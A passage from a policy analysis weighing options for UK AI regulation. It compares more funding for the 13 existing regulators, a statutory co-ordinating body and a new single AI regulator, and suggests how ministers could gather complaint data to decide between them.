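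Ministers are closest to this position and have announced the fund for regulators' AI skills. Narayan said in February that he had seen Ofcom hire many more machine learning engineers. The unconfirmed government reply of 20 November also reportedly emphasised existing regulators. techUK, the technology industry's main trade body, welcomed the sector-based approach when it began in 2023. Large developers have worked with AISI voluntarily.

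Specialist regulators also notice problems that an AI regulator might miss. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that police facial recognition software was racially biased, with false match rates of up to 9.9% for Black women. She also pointed out that police in London used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Better software would not change that disparity, which an equality regulator should be good at spotting.

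But more money would not create an employment regulator or a system of prior approval, and a victim would still have to guess which of the 13 regulators to contact.

### A co-ordinating body

A co-ordinating body could take complaints, pass them to the right regulator and track the outcomes. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central body, established by statute, that would convene the existing regulators, find and fill gaps, and make sure each regulator had enough resources. It could also lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which would get its own legal basis.

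This would make it harder for companies to exploit divisions between regulators. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, warned MPs and peers that technology companies might try "running one regulator against another", according to Computer Weekly. She wanted regulators to be able to share information more easily and carry out compulsory audits.

The government itself needs better co-ordination too. In February Narayan was minister for AI, but a colleague was responsible for the use of AI in public services. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that each department was responsible for its own ethical standards.

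But a co-ordinator with no powers of its own could easily become another forum. Britain has tried something similar before. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator but that existing regulators needed guidance from a central body. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports that the committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to provide this guidance, with a statutory basis to protect its independence. The Centre never got that statutory basis, and in 2024 ministers renamed it and kept it as a unit inside the science department.

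### A new regulator

Narayan made an unexpectedly good case for a new regulator in his October speech. He said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He concluded that the government needed "institutions with deep expertise" as well as laws. He was using this history to introduce AISI, but the factory inspectors could enter mills and enforce the law, which AISI cannot do. In the same speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without mentioning a new regulator.

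His example also supports Stephenson, because only four inspectors covered thousands of mills. A new AI regulator with a small budget could be as ineffective as an old one.

Expertise is probably the strongest reason to create a single AI regulator. Ofcom can afford 60 AI experts, but the EHRC could not hire such a team without giving up much of its other work, and some of the 13 regulators are presumably in a similar position. A central regulator could employ one good team and lend it to the others. It could also take responsibility for recruitment and other fields that have no regulator, and small companies might prefer to ask one body about AI rather than several.

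The main disadvantage of a single regulator is the time it would take to set up. The public would have to wait for it to recruit staff, as well as for the law and the codes. If the new regulator took its experts from Ofcom and AISI, it would weaken both while it was getting started. AISI already pays less than private companies, so hiring a second team of the same quality would be difficult.

Prior approval would make delays more serious. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator, which must approve plans for high-rise buildings before work starts. It was supposed to decide on new towers within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than six months. An AI regulator with a similar backlog could keep medical or accessibility tools from people who needed them, and ministers would soon be under pressure to weaken it.

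A statute would not completely protect a single AI regulator's independence. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, a statutory regulator, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. Parliament could help by giving the new regulator a guaranteed source of income, such as a fee on large developers, and by limiting ministers' power to remove its leaders.

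### What would help to decide

These options can be combined. A fairly small statutory body could receive complaints, co-ordinate the existing regulators and use its own powers only where no other regulator had any. This would provide much of what the committee described as a "central point of contact" without moving work out of the EHRC or the ICO. The EHRC could receive more money in the meantime, and AISI could get a legal right to test models without taking on enforcement duties.

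Ministers could find out fairly cheaply whether that would be enough. They could ask the 13 regulators to record every complaint about AI for a year, including those they passed on or turned away. If most of the failures were at regulators that had the right powers but too few staff, more funding would be the better answer. If regulators kept passing complaints to each other, a co-ordinating body would help. A large number of complaints that no regulator could accept would be a strong argument for a new one, particularly if the complaints came from several sectors.

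Many people do not know that AI has affected them, so complaints would miss some of the harm. Regulators could also audit a sample of tools in recruitment, benefits and policing, and count the faults they could not act on.

The useful figures for AISI would be how often developers refused or delayed access, and how often they released a model without fixing serious problems AISI had found. Ministers could publish the totals without naming companies. If refusals were rare and delays short, Narayan's defence of the voluntary system would look much stronger than it did in September.

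EU countries may eventually provide a comparison, since the AI Act lets each decide how to organise enforcement. Spain has created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland plans to divide the work among existing regulators, with a central office to co-ordinate them. Because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, it will probably be 2029 before anyone can tell which handles complaints better.
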